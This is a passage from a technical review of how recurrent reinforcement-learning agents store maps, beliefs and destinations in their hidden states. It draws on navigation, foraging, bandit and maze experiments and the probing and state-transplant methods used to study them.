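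The network that drew the map supplied some of its content. If an agent had walked along one wall, for example, the network often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor, because it had learned from other buildings that walls often come in such pairs. The researchers acknowledge that the agent's memory alone would not have been enough to produce the map.

The memory is also selective. Another network estimated where the agent had been up to 256 steps earlier. For positions 100 steps back, its average error was 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres when it received a hidden state from an unrelated run. It did worse on positions within detours, which are stretches of path that roughly form a loop. In a hand-labelled sample of 216 episodes, 62% contained at least one detour, and the average detour lasted 101 steps. Forgetting detours makes sense for an agent with limited memory, since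 they did not help it on the trip.

Predictions of the blind agent's future positions were better than chance at ten steps ahead but not over long periods. The Sokoban agent's box movements were predictable much further ahead, but that agent sees the whole board. The blind agent doesn't yet know which way will be blocked, and its hidden state contains much more information about where it has been than about where it will go.

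Agents that can see may not need such a map. When Wijmans and colleagues repeated the floor-plan test on an agent with a depth camera, the trained agent's memory gave slightly worse floor plans than an untrained agent's by the overlap score (40.1% against 42.9%) but better ones by another measure of accuracy. Other studies have found spatial information in sighted agents, though not necessarily a floor plan. In *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) decoded which nearby locations an agent could reach and how far it had come from its starting point. In *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) found parts of the scene's structure in a robot's memory, along with short-range plans. The robot received its destination as a constant input, as the blind agents did.

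### Giving one agent's memory to another

Wijmans and colleagues also tested whether the memory was useful for navigation. They let an agent travel from a start S to a target T and saved its final hidden and cell states. A second agent with the same architecture, sensors and kind of training then started at S with those states instead of the usual zeros, and had to reach T. Neither agent had trained in the test buildings.

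The second agent's average route score was 85.0%, compared with the first agent's 62.9%. About 13 points of this 22-point improvement came from the first agent's experience, which is a large effect. When the researchers gave a second agent an empty memory, or the memory of an untrained agent, it still scored about 72%, roughly nine points above the first agent. About three of those nine points arose because the second agent ran only in episodes that the first had completed.

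Much of the gain came from skipping detours, but the second agent also crossed floor that the first had never visited. In episodes where the first agent had done worse than average, the second agent's path was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point of the first agent's path. Replaying the first agent's route with the loops removed would not produce that gap.

The second agent has its own weights, not a copy of the first agent's. Its training episodes began with states taken from the first agent, so it had thousands of opportunities to learn how the first agent encodes information. It is best understood as a probe that produces a route instead of a label. Its success proves that the first agent's final state contains enough information about a new building for a network trained to read that state to find a shorter route through the building. The experiment doesn't establish whether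 the first agent could have taken those shortcuts itself, or whether it consulted a map while it walked.

A more direct test would return the first agent to the start with its own memory intact. In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, Li and Liu (2025) trained an agent under roughly these conditions. It moved through 10 × 10 mazes with a view of 3 × 3 squares, and each time it reached the goal, the program returned it to the start without resetting its hidden state. Its paths became shorter over successive attempts, so it was clearly using information it had stored itself. Disturbing the dimensions of the hidden state most closely related to its paths doubled the length of those paths and halved its success rate. The agent needed that information, but the disturbance did not send it to a different place, and a disturbance may also make an agent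 get lost by making its state generally abnormal.

Wijmans and colleagues' most useful result for the question of goals comes from second agents trained to start at T and go back to S. The first agent's memory helped just as much on this return trip, so the stored information does not favour one end of the journey. The second agent's input specified its destination, and the memory helped it get there.

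### Foraging in ForageWorld

The agents in ForageWorld choose their own destinations. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, built this simulated world on a grid of 96 × 96 squares, of which an agent sees the 9 × 11 around it. The agent eats cows, drinks from lakes, sleeps, and avoids predators. Cows appear at fixed places, wander off, and become scarce when the agent eats them, so it has to leave a patch and come back later. The layout changes with every episode. The reward at each step depends only on the agent's condition:

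r = 0.1 × (1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5))

The agent earns 0.5 per step when its levels of health, food, water and energy are all above 5, and 0.3 when one of them is below 5. The reward formula has no term for places. The agent's input includes the current value of all four levels, so it does not need to remember that it is hungry.

The network is built around a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM with a single state vector, here of 512 numbers. In the main experiments, the researchers also trained the network to output the agent's position relative to its starting point. This extra objective, called an auxiliary loss, shapes the hidden state directly because the network computes both the position and the policy from that same vector.

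Trained agents began an episode by walking outward in widening loops. Later they returned to food patches by direct routes, though they kept exploring and sometimes went back to the starting point. They ate about once every 95 steps. When the researchers replaced the GRU with a network that had no memory, the agents performed considerably worse, getting stuck in small areas and dying much sooner. The agents therefore need some form of memory, but this test cannot identify which. An agent that cannot tell where it has already looked would explore badly even if it could remember the food patches.

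### How the agents choose a patch

To find out what influences the choice of patch, Simmons-Edler and colleagues went back 50 steps from each time an agent ate. They fitted a logistic regression to predict which known patch the agent would use, based on its history at each one. The data covered 7,978 choices by five agents.

| Feature of the patch | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Time since the last visit | −0.598 |
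| Number of cows seen there | 0.531 |
| Error in the agent's estimate of its position there | 0.095 |
| Encounters with predators there | −0.093 |
| Rate of eating there | −0.080 |
| Time spent there | −0.064 |
| Rate of drinking there | 0.007 (not significant) |

The agents mostly returned to patches they had visited recently and where they had seen many cows. The other effects are small. The paper describes a mild preference for patches where the agent had spent longer, but the coefficient is negative. The model scored 0.12 on a standard measure of fit, where zero means the features explain nothing, so much about the choices remains unexplained.

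Simmons-Edler and colleagues interpret the pattern as memory-guided choice between several objectives. A simpler explanation is that an agent could produce the two largest coefficients by drifting around its neighbourhood and eating whatever it met, without remembering any patch. In this analysis, a patch counts as chosen if the agent eats there within 50 steps. Recently visited patches are usually close by, and the regression has no term for distance. A wandering agent is also most likely to find a cow in a patch that has many. The direct return journeys count against this explanation, but the evidence for them is mainly plots of individual trajectories.

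The regression also leaves out hunger and thirst, though a separate analysis suggests that they matter. The researchers sorted the agents' movement into short-, medium- and long-range modes and looked for variables that predicted a switch between them. The agent's food level was among the most important predictors, along with nearby cows, predators, and the error in its estimated position.

### Position, with and without the extra training

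Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained linear decoders to predict, from the hidden state, how far and in which direction the agent had moved over a given number of past steps or would move over future ones. The decoders beat a baseline of average movement for up to 50 to 100 steps into the past or future. The researchers take this as evidence of long-range memory and planning.

Removing the auxiliary loss reduced the decoders' accuracy to chance. It also reduced performance in large arenas, though not in small ones, and the agents' general pattern of movement changed little. Evidently, the reward alone had not led the network to encode the agent's position in a form that a linear decoder could read. The decodable position depends on an objective the designers added, although the paper's abstract attributes planning-like behaviour purely to emergent dynamics. The agents in the patch regression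 had this objective too, since one of the features is the error in their estimated position.

Even with the auxiliary loss, the forecasts may not reflect a plan. Suppose an agent is 30 squares east of its starting point in a world where agents tend to return towards the middle. On average, it will have moved east over the previous 100 steps and will move west over the next 100. A decoder that can read the current position can therefore predict both movements somewhat better than the baseline, even if the network stores neither its past path nor its next destination. This would also explain why both predictions disappear together when the network no longer represents position. A decoder given only the agent's true position would be a better baseline, because any improvement from adding the hidden state would have to come from memory or intention.

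### A map and a destination

The same map can be used to reach any place on it, as the return trip in Wijmans and colleagues' experiment shows. To act, an agent must combine the map with something that favours one place over the others. The blind agents use the target's coordinates. A ForageWorld agent could use its hunger and thirst, choosing the place that best meets its needs afresh at every step. Its hidden state would then hold a map and a record of patches, but no destination.

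Such an agent could still walk steadily to one place. Suppose it scores each place by how many units it lacks of the resource there, minus a tenth of the distance in squares. It lacks 4 units of food and 3 of water, with cows 10 squares to the west and a lake 10 squares to the east. The cows score 4 − 1 = 3 and the lake scores 3 − 1 = 2, so it goes west. After five steps the scores are 3.5 and 1.5, and the gap has widened only because the agent is now closer to the cows and farther from the lake. An observer would see it set off for the cows and keep going until it arrived, although it makes a new decision at each step.

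Language models provide an example of a network repeatedly deriving a goal. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied a model as it wrote programs with several parts. They found activations that represented the next part before the model began to write it and remained recognisable while it did. Inserting these activations into a program in another language could make the model write the same operation there. The model has no recurrent state, though, and the researchers argue that it repeatedly reads the goal from the instructions and compares it with the code written so far. When they changed what the relevant components read from the instructions midway through a part, the model switched to a different part. A representation can therefore be present throughout a task without the network carrying it from step to step.

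For the blind agents, the corresponding test is to remove the target's coordinates halfway through a trip. An agent that still reached the target must have remembered the target's location. Failure would be less informative, since the agent never had to reach the target without the coordinates in training.

A test in ForageWorld could check whether the agent's earlier choice still affects where it goes. In the example above, researchers could change the agent's water reading to show a shortage of 6 units for two steps, so that it walks two squares towards the lake, and then restore the true reading. The cows would now score 4 − 1.2 = 2.8 and the lake 3 − 0.8 = 2.2. An agent that decides afresh from its position, map and current needs would turn back, while one with a stored destination would continue to the lake. If the agent continued, researchers could look for the part of the hidden state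 responsible and edit it to see whether the agent headed for the cows instead.

Neuroscientists have recorded a signal in rats that resembles a stored destination. Basu, Gebauer and colleagues (2021), in *The orbitofrontal cortex maps future navigational goals*, found neurons whose activity indicated where a rat would go next. The signal appeared before the rat set off and lasted throughout the journey, although the rat could not sense the destination from a distance. When a rat was about to go to the wrong place, the signal at the start of the trial predicted that place. These errors help distinguish a signal for where the rat will go from a signal for where it should go, since the two places are the same on correct trials.

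A similar decoder for ForageWorld would have to predict the next patch at the moment of departure, and do so more accurately than a decoder given the agent's position, needs and history at each patch. It would also have to distinguish the destination from the route to it. In *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (2016), one agent's memory states formed only two main clusters for four goal locations, because goals in opposite arms of the maze required the same sequence of turns. Simmons-Edler and colleagues decoded their agents' future positions, but not which patch the agents were heading for, and they did not edit the hidden state to change that destination.

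## Bandit agents that infer their task in memory

In a bandit problem, an agent chooses among several slot-machine arms, each of which pays out with its own probability, and it starts without knowing those probabilities. Remembering a building's layout doesn't tell an agent which place is worth reaching, but a bandit agent learns about reward itself. Bandit problems are therefore a natural place to look for a goal that an agent acquires during a run. In simple bandit problems, researchers can also calculate exactly what an ideal agent would remember and compare a network's hidden state with it.

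### Learning while the weights stay fixed

Two groups described the method in November 2016. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) at DeepMind trained LSTMs in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, and Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) at Berkeley and OpenAI trained GRUs in *RL^2*. Both groups trained a single network on a long series of related problems, which is the core of meta-reinforcement learning. In most reinforcement learning, only the training algorithm receives the reward, which it uses to change the weights. Here the network also receives its last action and the resulting reward as inputs, so its hidden state can keep a record of which actions were rewarded.

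Wang and colleagues' basic experiment had two arms:

1. The program draws a payout probability for each arm, uniformly between 0 and 1, and resets the LSTM's state.
2. The agent makes 100 pulls. Before each one it receives its previous action, the previous reward and the number of the pull.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to increase total reward, and a new problem begins.
4. After 20,000 problems, the researchers freeze the weights and test the agent on 300 new ones.

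During the test only the activations can change, so the agent has to use its hidden state to choose better as it gains experience. The LSTM, with only 48 units, lost less reward to bad pulls than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard bandit algorithms. Thompson sampling draws a plausible payout probability for each arm and pulls the arm with the highest draw, while UCB gives a bonus to arms it has rarely tried. The LSTM did worse than the Gittins index method, which is optimal for this problem. These figures average the best five of 100 training settings, so they don't measure how reliably the method learns. When the researchers removed the reward input, performance fell to chance.

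Duan and colleagues treat each pull as a separate episode and reset the hidden state only when a new problem begins. With five arms and 100 pulls, their agent earned 78.7 on average, against 78.3 for the Gittins method. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it earned 438.9 against 463.7. They then trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins method's choices, and it did equally well. The network could evidently hold and use the necessary information, so the agent fell short because learning by reward was difficult.

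The weights also encode regularities shared by the whole family of problems. Wang and colleagues trained some agents on pairs of arms whose payout probabilities added up to 1, so that a loss on one arm was evidence in favour of the other. These agents did better on such pairs than agents trained on independent arms, but worse when the arms were independent. An agent's response to a given run of wins and losses therefore depends on its training as well as its memory.

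### The task as a hidden variable

In an ordinary partly observed problem, the agent may not know where it is. Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, describe meta-reinforcement learning as a problem of the same kind in which the only unknown is the task, w. The program chooses w at the start and keeps it fixed. If every task starts from the same situation, the correct belief about w is

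b(w) = p(w | history) ∝ p(w) · ∏ P(r, x′ | x, a, w)

Here p(w) is how often the task occurs in training, x is the agent's situation, a its action, r the reward and x′ the next situation. The product covers every step so far. Each factor is the probability that task w would produce the reward and next situation observed at that step, so tasks that better predict the history gain weight. The formula omits the agent's reasons for choosing its actions because only the consequences of those actions are evidence about the task. The belief b is a sufficient statistic, so the best policy needs only b and the present situation. In a bandit the situation never changes, so the policy needs only b.

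Humplik and colleagues gave some agents a separate belief network and trained it on the true description of each task, which was available only during training. On a bandit with 20 arms, these agents did better than a plain LSTM. In a harder environment, a ball had to roll over tiles in an unknown order. The belief network's probability for the correct order rose quickly each time the agent discovered another tile. Once the agent had found the first two tiles, the network narrowed the third to their neighbours, as the rules required. These beliefs are easy to read because the researchers trained the network to produce them, so they don't show that an agent would form them from reward alone.

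Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, argue that a meta-trained network must do as well as a Bayes-optimal agent if it reaches the highest possible average reward. A Bayes-optimal agent starts with the correct probability of each task, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward given its updated beliefs. This maximises average reward across tasks drawn with the starting probabilities, and meta-training optimises the network for the same quantity.

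Ortega and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the network's memory comes to update sufficient statistics. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) describes the result as a model with fixed parameters that runs an adaptive algorithm through its activations. The claim about memory needs its own evidence, because networks with quite different memories can make the same choices.

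### Four pulls on one arm

For a bandit whose arms pay either 1 or nothing, an agent's belief about each arm reduces to counts of wins and losses. A Beta(α, β) distribution describes what the agent believes about an arm's payout probability, and Beta(1, 1) treats all probabilities as equally likely. Each win adds 1 to α, each loss adds 1 to β, and the expected payout is α / (α + β).

| Result on A | Belief about A | Expected payout of A | Expected payout of B |
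|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | Beta(1, 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| win | Beta(2, 1) | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| win | Beta(3, 1) | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| loss | Beta(3, 2) | 3/5 | 1/2 |
| win | Beta(4, 2) | 2/3 | 1/2 |

If the loss had come first, the final belief would still be Beta(4, 2), so an ideal agent can forget the order of its results. This saves a lot of memory, because 20 pulls of two arms can produce 4²⁰ histories, or about 1.1 trillion, but only 1,771 different sets of win and loss counts.

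With one pull left, the agent should choose A, which has the higher expected payout, but with more pulls left it should also consider what it could learn. The effect is easiest to calculate if the agent already knows that A pays 2/3 of the time. With 20 pulls left, staying with A yields 13.33 wins on average. Trying B once loses 1/6 of a win on average. If B loses, the agent goes back to A. If B wins, its expected payout rises to 2/3, the same as A's, so trying it again doesn't lower the expected total. B wins both times in one third of cases. Its expected payout is then 3/4, and the agent gains 1/12 of a win on each of the 18 remaining pulls by staying with it. The average gain is 18 × 1/12 × 1/3 = 1/2, so this plan yields 13.67 wins. With only eight pulls left, the average gain would equal the 1/6 lost by trying B.

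A Gittins index is a score for each arm that includes the value of the information gained by pulling it, and the optimal agent pulls the arm with the highest index. Meta-training can produce similar behaviour without an explicit bonus for exploring. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the objective counts reward over the agent's whole time on a task, so information gained early can increase the total.

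Wang and colleagues tested this with 11 arms and five pulls. One of the first ten arms gave a reward of 5, and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1, and the amount indicated which arm gave 5. A random pull among the first ten gives 1.4 on average, compared with 0.55 for the eleventh. But pulling the eleventh arm once and then the best arm four times earns 20.55 on average, while trying the first ten one by one and staying with the best once it is found earns 11. The trained agent pulled the eleventh arm first, then the best one.

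### Replacing memory with the answer

Alver and Precup (2021) tested the belief account in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* by comparing an ordinary meta-reinforcement-learning agent with one whose hidden state they reset after every episode. They told the reset agent which task it was in from the second episode onwards. They reasoned that if the two agents behaved alike, the ordinary agent must be carrying a belief about the task.

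The bandit had one arm that always paid 1 and one that never paid, with ten pulls per problem. Both agents chose at random on the first pull and correctly from then on, earning an average of 9.5 per problem. In a second environment, the reward was at the left or right end of a corridor, and the agent made two trips. Both agents searched for it on the first trip and went straight to it on the second, reaching it in 15.5 steps on average.

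Alver and Precup conclude that the hidden state acts as a belief. Their experiment shows, more narrowly, that the ordinary agent did as well using its memory as an agent that was told the task. After one pull in this bandit, no uncertainty remains, so the agent needs to remember only one bit. As in the T-maze, that bit could equally be the belief "A gives the reward" or the plan "pull A".

Degrees of confidence would help to distinguish an agent that holds a belief about each arm's payout from one that remembers only its preferred arm. The beliefs Beta(4, 2) and Beta(40, 20) both give an expected payout of 2/3, but another loss lowers the first to 0.57 and the second only to 0.66. An agent that remembered only its preferred arm could not react differently in the two cases.

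The belief account also helps explain a surprising result from Wang and colleagues, who used a task that neuroscientists designed to distinguish model-free from model-based choice. One of the agent's two actions led to the first state with probability 0.75 and to the second with probability 0.25, and the other action reversed these probabilities. One state usually gave a reward and the other rarely did. After reaching the usually rewarded state by the less likely route, a simple model-free learner would repeat the action it had just taken. The trained network tended to switch to the action that more often led to that state, even though it had been trained with a model-free algorithm.

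Alver and Precup point out that a correct belief update requires knowing how actions change the situation, so we should expect behaviour that looks model-based. In this task the transition probabilities were the same in every episode, so the agent could have stored that knowledge in its weights. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the pattern of choices has other possible explanations.

### Comparing a network with the ideal agent

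In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the stronger claim about memory. They trained LSTMs on 14 tasks for which they could compute the Bayes-optimal solution. In ten, the network predicted the next item in a random sequence, such as tosses of a biased coin. The other four were two-armed bandits, two with win-or-lose payouts and two with payouts drawn from a normal distribution. Every episode lasted 20 steps, and they trained ten networks on each task.

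The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents. The researchers compared probabilities on the prediction tasks, but expected rewards on the bandits, because different choices there can be equally good. Separate training runs began differently but ended close to the same optimal behaviour. Networks without recurrence, which received only the most recent observations, did much worse when limited to a short window of them.

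To compare the memories, Mikulik and colleagues treated each agent as a state machine, which takes an input, moves to a new state and produces an output. Machine M simulates machine N if some map φ translates the states of N into states of M such that

φ(g_N(s, x)) = g_M(φ(s), x)  and  f_N(s, x) = f_M(φ(s), x)

where s is a state of N that it reaches during a run, x an input, g the rule for updating the state and f the rule for producing an output. The first condition means that translating and then updating gives the same state as updating and then translating. The second means that both machines produce the same output. If each machine simulates the other, they are computationally equivalent.

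Real networks never meet these conditions exactly, so the researchers measured how close they came:

1. They gave both agents identical histories. For bandits, they replayed the trained network's actions and rewards to the optimal agent.
2. They reduced the LSTM's hidden and cell states to as many dimensions as the optimal agent's statistic, which has two to four. These dimensions kept 88% to 97% of the variance in the trained network's state.
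3. They trained a small network, φ, to translate one agent's states into the other's, using 500 episodes, and tested it on 500 more.
4. They calculated the state dissimilarity, which is the mean squared error between the translated states and the real ones.
5. They put each translated state into the receiving agent and compared its output with the original agent's. The difference is the output dissimilarity.

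The fifth step is a transplant between agents with different codes, and φ supplies the translation that such a transplant needs.

Translating from the network to the optimal agent worked well, with low output dissimilarity and, in almost all cases, low state dissimilarity. In the other direction, the network did not always produce the right output from a translated state. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that this is because the network keeps more than the minimal statistic. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads put the optimal agent in the same state, two heads and one tail, but they may put the network in two different states. A map from the network to the optimal agent can merge those two states, but a map back cannot determine which one is correct, because the optimal agent's state does not include the order of the flips.

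This explanation is plausible because nothing in training penalises the network for remembering the order. Part of the mismatch may instead come from how the researchers put a translated state into the LSTM. They filled the LSTM's remaining dimensions with average values, and some of the missing detail could affect the output.

If the network keeps the order of the coin tosses, a probe might recover that order very accurately, even though the network doesn't need it to predict well.

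### What an untrained network already stores

On the bandit tasks, Mikulik and colleagues found low state dissimilarity even before training. A map could translate the states of an untrained network into the optimal agent's counts, often about as well as it could for a trained network. They attribute this to a "reservoir effect". A large recurrent network with random weights is likely to send every history to a different state, so its state preserves the whole history without being trained to. A sufficiently powerful decoder can then compute the counts from that state.

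A single number can illustrate this. Suppose a memory follows the fixed rule

h(t+1) = h(t)/10 + d

where d is 2 for a win and 1 for a loss. Starting from zero, two wins, a loss and another win produce 2, 2.2, 1.22 and 2.122. The digits of 2.122 list the results from newest to oldest. A decoder that counts the 2s and the 1s finds three wins and one loss, and from these it can compute Beta(4, 2). The memory itself has learned nothing about bandits. A linear probe would struggle with this code, because the size of the number depends mostly on the latest result.

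A successful decoder therefore isn't enough to show that training taught a network to track a belief. Researchers also need to run the decoder on an untrained network, as Wijmans and colleagues did for their blind agents' floor plans. Output dissimilarity is a stricter measure, because the receiving agent must produce the right behaviour from the translated state. When Mikulik and colleagues considered both measures and both directions, untrained networks did not resemble the optimal agents.

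### Training the network to predict

Reward may not push a network to discard useless detail, but another training objective might. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues tested this idea in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (October 2025). Their agents had a recurrent layer of 256 units followed by a narrow bottleneck layer, which fed the policy. In the standard version, the whole network was trained on reward. In the predictive version, the recurrent and bottleneck layers learned only to predict the next observation and reward, and the policy learned to act on the bottleneck layer's output.

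Both versions came close to the optimal reward on a two-armed bandit with 40 pulls, but their internal states differed. The table shows the state dissimilarity, multiplied by 100, when the researchers translated the optimal agent's state into each layer.

| Layer | Reward training | Predictive training |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 5.38 | 0.81 |
| Recurrent | 11.43 | 21.37 |

Predictive training brought the bottleneck much closer to the ideal belief but moved the recurrent layer farther from it. In one bandit whose payouts changed over time, however, the recurrent layer also moved closer, from 10.26 to 4.86, though the bottleneck was still closer at 1.09.

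The network recomputes the bottleneck at every step and passes only the recurrent layer forward. It therefore still carries a detailed record through time, and extracts a compact belief from it whenever it has to act. That compactness may not be due to prediction alone, because the predictive version also included a penalty for moving the bottleneck far from its previous value. Without this penalty, translation from the bottleneck to the optimal agent became less accurate on the two-armed bandit, with the dissimilarity rising from 1.77 to 4.21.

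The benefits were clearer on harder tasks. Kuo and colleagues used a version of the 11-arm problem in which the agent received each reward as a plain number, which was harder to read than the categories Wang and colleagues had used. The standard agent learned to pull the informative arm first but did not consistently use the information it gained, while the predictive agent found the optimal strategy.

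In another task, the agent had to choose between two doors, one hiding treasure and the other a tiger that sometimes moved. It could listen for clues at a small reward penalty. The agents trained with clues that were right 70% of the time, then were tested on new episodes with clues that were right 80% of the time. The predictive agent's average return was −15.9, compared with −25.6 for the standard agent. An agent with a better belief may adapt more easily to a changed task, although the two agents also differed in how they learned.

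### When reward and memory come apart

The argument that meta-training leads to Bayes-optimal behaviour assumes that training succeeds. In *When Does Reward Teach State?* (July 2026), Allchin examined what happens when it may not. Each task used a finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a few states as it reads symbols. In the parity task, for example, the state records whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. At each step, the agent had a one-half chance of choosing the next symbol; otherwise, the program chose it at random. The agent could see every symbol and the time remaining, but not the machine's state. It earned a reward of 1 if the machine ended in an accepting state, such as "even", and nothing otherwise.

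Allchin tests whether a network learns to compute and remember a fact it needs. Allchin notes that this is not a test of beliefs under uncertainty, because the symbols completely determine the machine's state. Allchin calculated the best possible success rate for each task, trained GRU agents, and used a linear probe to look for the machine's state in their activations. A separate test with direct supervision confirmed that a GRU could represent that state.

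The main test used 153 random automata that played no part in developing the method. In 103 of them, which Allchin calls permutation automata, no symbol sent two different states to the same next state. These are demanding because the agent can't recover the state from the last few symbols alone.

| Outcome | Permutation automata | Other automata |
|---|---|---|
| Probe did not recover the state | 86 | 20 |
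| Probe recovered the state, but reward was below 85% of the optimum | 8 | 13 |
| Probe recovered the state, and reward was at least 85% of the optimum | 9 | 17 |

In only 2 of the 106 cases where the agent failed to represent the state did it reach 85% of the best possible reward. Agents reached that mark on 28 automata, and the probe found the state in 26 of them. High reward was therefore good evidence, though not proof, that the agent had learned the state. Low reward was less informative, because the agent may have lacked the state or had it and used it badly.

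Allchin edited activations to help test whether the agent used the state it represented. On one task, the state could be read from the activations, but the agent earned poor reward. When Allchin changed the activations to represent a different state, the agent switched to the predicted action in 4% to 47% of cases across five training runs, compared with 4% to 7% for random edits of the same size. In two of the runs, the edit was no better than a random one.

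Allchin offers a possible explanation for the difficulty of permutation automata. In the parity task, a single random symbol later in the episode makes "even" and "odd" equally likely at the end. Before the agent has learned to respond to later symbols, an early choice can affect the final reward only if the agent controls every remaining step. With ten steps left, that happens once in 1,024 episodes. The reward therefore carries almost no information about early choices, so training does little to make the network start keeping count. Bandits are easier in this respect because reward arrives after every pull. The close match that Mikulik and colleagues found may therefore not extend to tasks where reward comes late.

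### Which action pays

A bandit agent estimates which action yields reward and keeps that estimate in its hidden state. Wang and colleagues trained agents on two arms whose reward probabilities changed during the episode, quickly in some episodes and slowly in others. The trained agent lost less reward than the standard algorithms they tested, and it responded more strongly to new results when the changes came quickly. Because the agent gives up an arm when results no longer favor it, the preferred arm was never its goal by the strict standard applied to the T-maze.

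The agent's tendency to choose whatever seems rewarding stays the same as these estimates change. Training built this tendency into the weights, along with the range of tasks the agent can recognise. Alver and Precup use this to explain why a simulated ant robot that other researchers had trained to move forward could not adapt to moving backward. Its training tasks did not include moving backward, so its memory could not represent that this was now rewarded.

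Giving the agent false reward signals would separate its tendency to pursue reward from its estimate of which arm is better. Suppose researchers freeze the weights and swap the signals, so that when the agent pulls either of two arms, it receives the reward signal the other would have produced. The agent should come to prefer the worse arm, because the reward input is its only evidence about the arms' rewards. Its hidden state would then contain a false belief about reward, and it would act on this belief just as it acts on a true one. Resetting the state would erase the belief but leave the tendency intact.

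## Agents that learn a destination during an episode and keep it

Some agents learn where to go early in an episode and must act on it after the evidence is gone, unlike a bandit agent, which gets new evidence with every pull and updates its preference. In one study, an agent finds a hidden reward and has to return to it from different starting points. In another, an agent watches an expert visit a series of places and has to repeat the series alone. These agents come closer than any others in this literature to carrying a goal in memory. The imitating agent keeps following its route even when doing so loses it reward.

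### A hidden reward in a changing maze

Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, trained agents in mazes of 4 × 4 squares. Opposite edges of the maze join, so an agent that walks off the right side reappears on the left. Every 20-second episode has new walls and a new reward location, which stay fixed until it ends. Each time the agent reaches the reward, the program moves the agent to a random square, and it can earn the reward again by going back.

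The network has 100 gated recurrent units, the same type that the ForageWorld agents used. At each step it receives its own location, its previous action, the last reward, the walls and the elapsed time, but never the location of the reward. The program resets the hidden state at the start of each episode. As in other meta-reinforcement learning, the agent can keep the reward's location only in its hidden state. Storing which of the 16 possible squares holds the reward takes four bits.

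The agents trained for eight million episodes, and there are roughly 270 million possible mazes, so most of the test mazes were new to them. The five trained agents still searched almost as efficiently as possible and then returned to the reward by nearly the shortest routes. Memory seems to matter in the same way in similar tasks. Pedamonti, Mohinta and colleagues found that recurrent agents learned to navigate with limited visibility but purely feedforward agents did not (*Hippocampus supports multi-task reinforcement learning under partial observability*).

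This maze differs from the T-maze in its random starting points. The agent can't replay the route that worked last time, because the same turns won't lead to the reward from a different square. It can see the walls, so it can work out a new route if it remembers where the reward is. The remembered location therefore stays the same while the plans change. The network has to hold that location for only a few moves at a time, because each return to the reward renews the evidence of where it is.

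### Reading the location from the hidden state

The network also predicts where the reward is by giving a probability to each of the 16 squares. A small additional network computes these probabilities from the hidden state and the chosen action. While the agent is still searching, the probability on the true square rises with the number of squares it has visited. An ideal searcher would show the same pattern. After checking eight squares without success, it would give each of the other eight a probability of 1/8, and it would become certain once it found the reward. Jensen and colleagues see the rise as consistent with the view that such agents carry a belief about their task.

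The agents learned this readable prediction from labels as well as reward. Training gave the network the true location as a label and penalised it for assigning that location a low probability. The policy would need the location in some form anyway, since the agent can't return efficiently without it. But the extra training may explain why the location is so easy to read, as such training did for position in ForageWorld.

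### Pausing to imagine a route

Instead of moving, the agent can choose to imagine a route, which the researchers call a rollout:

1. The square that the network considers most likely to hold the reward becomes the target.
2. The network picks a move from its own policy and predicts which square the move would lead to.
3. It receives the input it would get on that square and picks another move. The rollout ends when it reaches the target or after eight moves.
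4. The network goes back to its real location and to the hidden state it had before the rollout. It then receives the list of imagined moves as an extra input, along with one bit that indicates whether they reached the target.

A rollout takes 120 milliseconds of the episode and a real move takes 400, so imagining a route is worthwhile if it shortens the trip by more than 0.3 moves on average.

The designers built the rollouts into the system, but the agent had to learn when to use them. After training, about 30% of the network's updates were rollouts. They were most common at the start of a trip and far from the reward. Networks of every size used fewer rollouts as training went on, presumably because rollouts have less to correct when the policy is better.

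To measure the benefit of rollouts, Jensen and colleagues took agents that had just found the reward for the first time, forced them to make a set number of rollouts from their new location, and allowed none for the rest of the trip. The trips became shorter with each increase in that number, up to at least 15. In ordinary play, 15 rollouts would be too many because they take as long as four and a half moves. When the researchers repeated the test with the feedback from the rollouts set to zero, so that the network ran for as many updates without receiving the rollouts' results, the trips shortened much less. Unlike the Sokoban agent, which benefits from extra updates even when its input stays the same, this agent benefits mainly from what the rollouts contain.

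### How an imagined route changes the next move

The next experiment compared successful rollouts with failed ones. The researchers drew rollouts from a single hidden state in a single maze until they had one that reached the target and one that didn't. The agent was more likely to make the first move it had imagined after the successful rollout, and less likely to after the failed one. The maze, the location and the agent's history were identical, so the difference must have come from the feedback.

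The feedback has to act through the hidden state. Jensen and colleagues propose that the state changes much as weights do in ordinary reinforcement learning:

Δh ∝ (R − b) · ∇ log P(route)

Here R measures how good the imagined route was, b is a baseline for comparison, P is the probability that the current policy would produce that route, and the gradient is taken with respect to h. If a route is better than the baseline, the state shifts to make that route more likely. The network's actual changes pointed in directions similar to those given by the formula. This match disappeared when the researchers altered the feedback to show a different first move from the one the agent had imagined.

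The remembered location determines which imagined routes count as successes, and those successes change what the agent does. A route that reaches the predicted square counts as a success even if the reward is somewhere else. The location therefore looks very much like an objective held in memory, unlike a remembered map, which could serve any destination. However, the designers wrote the procedure that sets the target and checks each route against it, so the agent is not an example of a mesa-optimizer that learned to search on its own.

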